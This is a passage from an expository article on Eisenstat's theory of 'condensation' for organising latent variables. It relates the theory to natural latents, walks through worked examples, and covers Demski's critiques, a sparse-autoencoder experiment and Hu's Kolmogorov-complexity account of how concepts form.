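Eisenstat also has a theorem for imperfect condensations, which bounds how uncertain someone who knows a suitable bundle of Bob's can still be about Alice's bundle. Bob's bundle can include more latents than the exact counterpart of Alice's, because some of the information may have leaked into neighbouring latents. The bound grows with the same two kinds of error: latents that the givens don't fully determine, and dependence between parts of the hierarchy that their common latents don't explain.

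### Natural latents as a special case

The two errors correspond closely to redundancy and mediation, the conditions that Wentworth and Lorell place on a natural latent. Suppose an agent files a latent $\Lambda$ above two observables and keeps a complete copy of each observable below it. The conditioned score then exceeds its minimum by

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$$

for a question about the first observable, and by

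$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda \mid X_1,X_2)$$

for a question about both. The first expression is the redundancy error for that observable. The second is the mediation error plus an amount no larger than the redundancy error. A natural latent with small errors therefore always gives a condensation with low scores, and the same construction works for more than two observables.

The two fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time had no exact natural latent, and they have no perfect condensation either. An agent that stores the first bit at the top retrieves 0.47 bits too many when it needs only the second. If it instead stores a hidden bit that each of the two copies with a small error rate, it retrieves 0.30 bits too many when it needs only one of them and 0.13 too many when it needs both.

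In the other direction, an agent can get many natural latents out of one condensation. For any set of givens, it gathers the latents that contribute to at least two of them. In a good condensation, these latents together approximately mediate between the givens, and the agent can approximately recover them even when any one given is left out. This is weaker than ordinary redundancy, which requires that the agent can recover them from each given alone. Ordinary redundancy holds when nearly all the information the givens share is in latents that contribute to every given in the set.

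The difference appears with three records when each pair shares its own random bit. No bit is in all three records, so only a constant is redundant over them. A constant doesn't explain why any two records are related, so there is no natural latent over the three. But filing each bit under the two records that contain it is a perfect condensation. Describing one record takes 2 bits, and describing two or all three takes 3. The three bits together are a natural latent in the weaker sense, because any two records reveal all of them.

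The agreement theorem for two natural latents is a special case of the agreement theorem for condensations. An agent that puts an exact natural latent at the top and the observables below it has a perfect condensation. Nothing is above the top latent, so its bundle is just that latent.

### Four clusters of points

A larger example has 36 points in a plane as its givens. The points always form four clusters in two pairs, and the clusters in each pair are fairly close together. All four clusters have roughly the same shape, either round or stretched along one of two diagonals.

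An agent could predict each point from all the earlier ones, as a language model predicts words. This is perfectly efficient for someone who wants all 36 points. But the random choices behind every earlier point also affect the last one, so answering a question about the last point alone requires all of those choices. Another common kind of model draws one long list of random numbers and uses a neural network to turn it into the whole picture, so answering any question requires the whole list.

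A condensation instead has a latent for the shape, which contributes to all 36 points. Below it are two latents for the centres of the groups, then four for the centres of the clusters, and one for each point's random variation. For most sets of points, the agent retrieves only a little more than the minimum. The scores aren't perfect because the points only partly reveal the latents. A single point is good evidence about where its cluster is, but almost none about the cluster's shape. If the three shapes are equally likely, retrieving the shape takes 1.58 bits, and a question about one point needs almost none of them.

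Condensation thus produces a model with several levels, each adding detail to the ones above. The levels can't contradict each other, as separate models of the same world can, because they belong to one joint distribution. In a perfect condensation, the files together also take up no more room than the most efficient compression of all the answers, since a visitor who asked every question would retrieve every file and no more data than the answers require.

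An agent might want to read only as far as the cluster's centre, which gives a point's rough location. The theory has no criterion for when this is worthwhile, because the latents must determine each given variable exactly and the scores apply only to complete answers. The theory also covers probabilities but not interventions, so the agent would need to check separately that the effects of its actions are consistent across levels.

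### Data that resist perfect filing

Suppose an agent wants to know the faces of two fair, independent coins and whether they match. Any two of these answers determine the third, but each pair is independent. In a perfect condensation, a latent that contributes to two of the answers would have to be a function of each, so it could only be a constant. The agent therefore needs three separate files and has to retrieve 3 bits to answer all three questions, although 2 would be enough. It could store only the two faces and work out whether they match, but then it would have to retrieve 2 bits to answer that one-bit question.

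Another agent could store the first face and the match, and read the extra bit when someone asks about the second face. The best arrangement depends on how often each question comes up. In the perfect case this frequency doesn't matter, because one arrangement requires reading the fewest bits for every set of questions.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat proposes weaker conditions that he calls almost perfect condensation. There must not be too many latents. Any large enough sample of the givens that a latent contributes to must nearly determine that latent, but a single given doesn't have to. The latents that two parts of the hierarchy share must explain nearly all the dependence between those parts.

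His example is a collection of biased dice, where each given variable is the sum of rolls of different dice. One sum gives little information about any die, but many sums reveal each die's bias. This works if each die contributes to many sums, each sum involves only a few dice, and no two dice contribute to nearly the same sums.

Eisenstat calls a condensation well separated if, roughly, its latents contribute to clearly different sets of givens. If two almost perfect condensations are both well separated, their latents should match one to one. If only one is, each of its latents should match a group of latents in the other. If neither is, a small set of latents in one should still determine each latent in the other. He says theorems like these can be proved, but only outlines how. A later proof connects these conditions to the original scores. Low conditioned scores imply the conditions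 about samples and dependence, but the converse requires a stronger condition about samples.

In many natural examples, the latents don't separate so cleanly. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat imagines a picture of a tree, where the colour at each point is a given. One latent describes the tree's overall shape, and others describe its branches. If the branches are tiny compared with the tree, an agent can learn the overall shape without sampling every branch. If a branch is large, missing it leaves the overall shape uncertain, so the two latents are no longer clearly separate. An agent also learns less from points close together than from the same number spread over the tree. Eisenstat therefore suggests replacing the number of points in a sample with a measure of how well they cover the region.

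A random walk has no natural boundaries. Suppose a counter starts at zero and goes up or down by 1 at random each step. Alice divides its history at step 500, and Bob divides it at steps 490 and 510. The position at step 500 has about 5.5 bits of entropy. Knowing the position at step 490 reduces this to 2.7 bits, and also knowing the position at step 510 reduces it to 2.2. Bob's two latents together narrow down Alice's latent at step 500, but neither is its counterpart. Eisenstat asks whether matching each latent to a few of the other person's is the best possible here.

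### Whose questions?

The theorems apply to agents who start with the same givens and assign them the same joint probabilities. The givens can be any variables the agents already believe in. Eisenstat avoids calling them observations because dividing what one observes into variables already imposes concepts on it.

This matters for an agent whose goal refers to something hidden. Suppose the givens in the vault example are the frames of the camera's video. In a perfect condensation every latent is a function of the givens, so no latent can record a theft that the video doesn't show. The agents could add "Is the diamond still there?" as a given, but they would have to understand this question in the same way, which was the original translation problem. Condensation is more useful for extending agreement than for creating it, because agents who share a few questions may be able to conclude that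 they share many other concepts.

Adding one question can also change how an agent should organise everything else. For example, the faces of two independent coins have a perfect condensation, with one file for each face. If the question of whether the faces match is added, there is no longer a perfect condensation, even though the agent could already work out the answer from the two faces.

Demski doubts that the model of retrieval is realistic. It ignores computation, so an answer that takes a century to work out from the files counts the same as one the clerk can read off directly. He also finds the rule about tags artificial. The benefit of a shared file depends on visitors asking about several records together. If they asked about only one at a time, two complete files would work just as well as separate files for the shared and private bits. Demski suggests counting storage as well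 as retrieval. Two complete files take 4 bits to store and the perfect arrangement takes 3, so the shared file would then be worth having even for single questions.

Demski still thinks the theory gives some evidence that different minds would organise the same problem in similar ways, because it includes a proof that they do under some conditions. A commenter asked how strong that evidence was, and was pessimistic about such mathematical theories because they often depend on assumptions that narrow their theorems in ways that are easy to miss, and may leave out something as important as how much computation is needed.

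### Relevance and the length of symbols

In a follow-up, Demski says that condensation adds local relevance to compression, meaning that an agent can answer typical questions from a small part of what it has stored. For example, a reader can tell whether a number is negative by looking for a minus sign, and can usually find a paper's topic in its title. Judging the mood of a party, by contrast, requires many scattered cues.

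Efficient codes tend to lose this property. Suppose each day is equally likely to be sunny, cloudy or rainy. Encoding each day separately, for example with 0, 10 and 11 for the three kinds of weather, uses an average of 1.67 bits per day, while the minimum is 1.585. Five days encoded together have 243 possible combinations, which fit into 8 bits, or 1.6 per day. But then no bit belongs to any one day, so a reader who wants Tuesday's weather has to decode all five days.

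The same difficulty affects the algorithmic version of condensation, which measures the length of actual strings instead of entropies. Recording one coin flip takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99.999 per cent of the time. Knowing the bias doesn't shorten the record of a single flip, so the agent has no reason to posit the bias as a latent unless it groups flips together. Demski proposes symbols of different lengths, with a symbol for an event of probability $p$ counting as $-\log_2 p$ bits. Each kind of weather would then have its own symbol of 1.585 bits, and heads on the biased coin would take almost no bits. He isn't sure how best to work this out in full.

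One researcher has tried the conditioned score on features extracted from small language models with sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity by a few active features at a time, and with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven planted features, the autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the ideal score. It also did better than principal components on the openings of children's stories. Principal components did better when the network had to remember which of 50 words had come first, because each autoencoder feature identified only one word. The score therefore seems able to compare methods, but the experiment didn't test whether two good condensations of the same data contain the same concepts.

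### Concepts that compete for new experience

Condensation assumes a fixed list of givens with fixed probabilities. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, instead asks how concepts should change as experience accumulates. For example, Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star before they recognised them as one object.

Hu measures information by Kolmogorov complexity. $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ is the length when the program can also use $y$. An agent's experience $I$ and two concepts $P_1$ and $P_2$ form a "determination" if any two of the three strings are enough to recover the third, up to a small logarithmic error. The cost of dividing the experience in this way is the excess information:

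$$\Delta = K(P_1) + K(P_2) - K(I)$$

The excess is large if the two concepts repeat each other or contain details that weren't in the experience. Suppose two records share a random 1,000-bit string and each also has a random 1,000-bit string of its own. The whole experience is 3,000 bits, and the two records total 4,000, so the excess is 1,000. Separate records of the morning star and the evening star would likewise repeat facts about the same planet, and merging them would remove the repetition.

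When a new piece of experience $X$ arrives, the concepts compete to explain it. If $P_i'$ is the concept $P_i$ after absorbing $X$, then $X$ should go to whichever concept has the lower value of

$$K(X \mid P_i) - K(X \mid P_i')$$

The enlarged concept already contains $X$, so the second term is usually small, and $X$ goes to the concept that gives it the shorter description. With a simple statistical code for points in space, this becomes the familiar clustering rule that assigns each point to the nearest centre. The agent can also remove a piece from a concept and reassign it to whichever other concept gives it the shortest description, so concepts can shrink, split and merge as well as grow.

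Hu's measure leaves the placement of shared information more open than condensation does. In the example with 3,000 bits, the agent could put the shared string with either private string and have zero excess. Condensation would give the shared string its own file, since someone may ask about either record. Hu's measure also gives zero excess when one concept holds all of the experience and the other is empty. Hu acknowledges this and relies on the agent's limited computing power to prevent it, because in practice a more specialised concept may give shorter descriptions of some of the experience.

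There is no theorem that two agents will reach the same division, but Hu proves that only finitely many divisions of a given experience have an excess below any fixed limit, and that each extra bit of excess at most roughly doubles the bound on their number. Moving a piece from one concept to another isn't always possible. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so an agent has to compare the best descriptions it has found so far, and a better compression method may later reverse an assignment.

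Agents can still communicate a concept with a short hint if they share some experience and a procedure for developing concepts. In Hu's example, two agents watch the same video, and one points out a cat in the first frame. The other uses the shared procedure to follow the cat through the remaining frames. Hu calls such a hint a ground and proves that the grounds for the two sides of a division must together be at least as complex as the division's excess information. Short hints can therefore pick out only divisions with little excess information. Unlike in condensation, the agents don't have to agree on a list of questions in advance, but if their experience or procedures differ, the same hint could lead them to different concepts.
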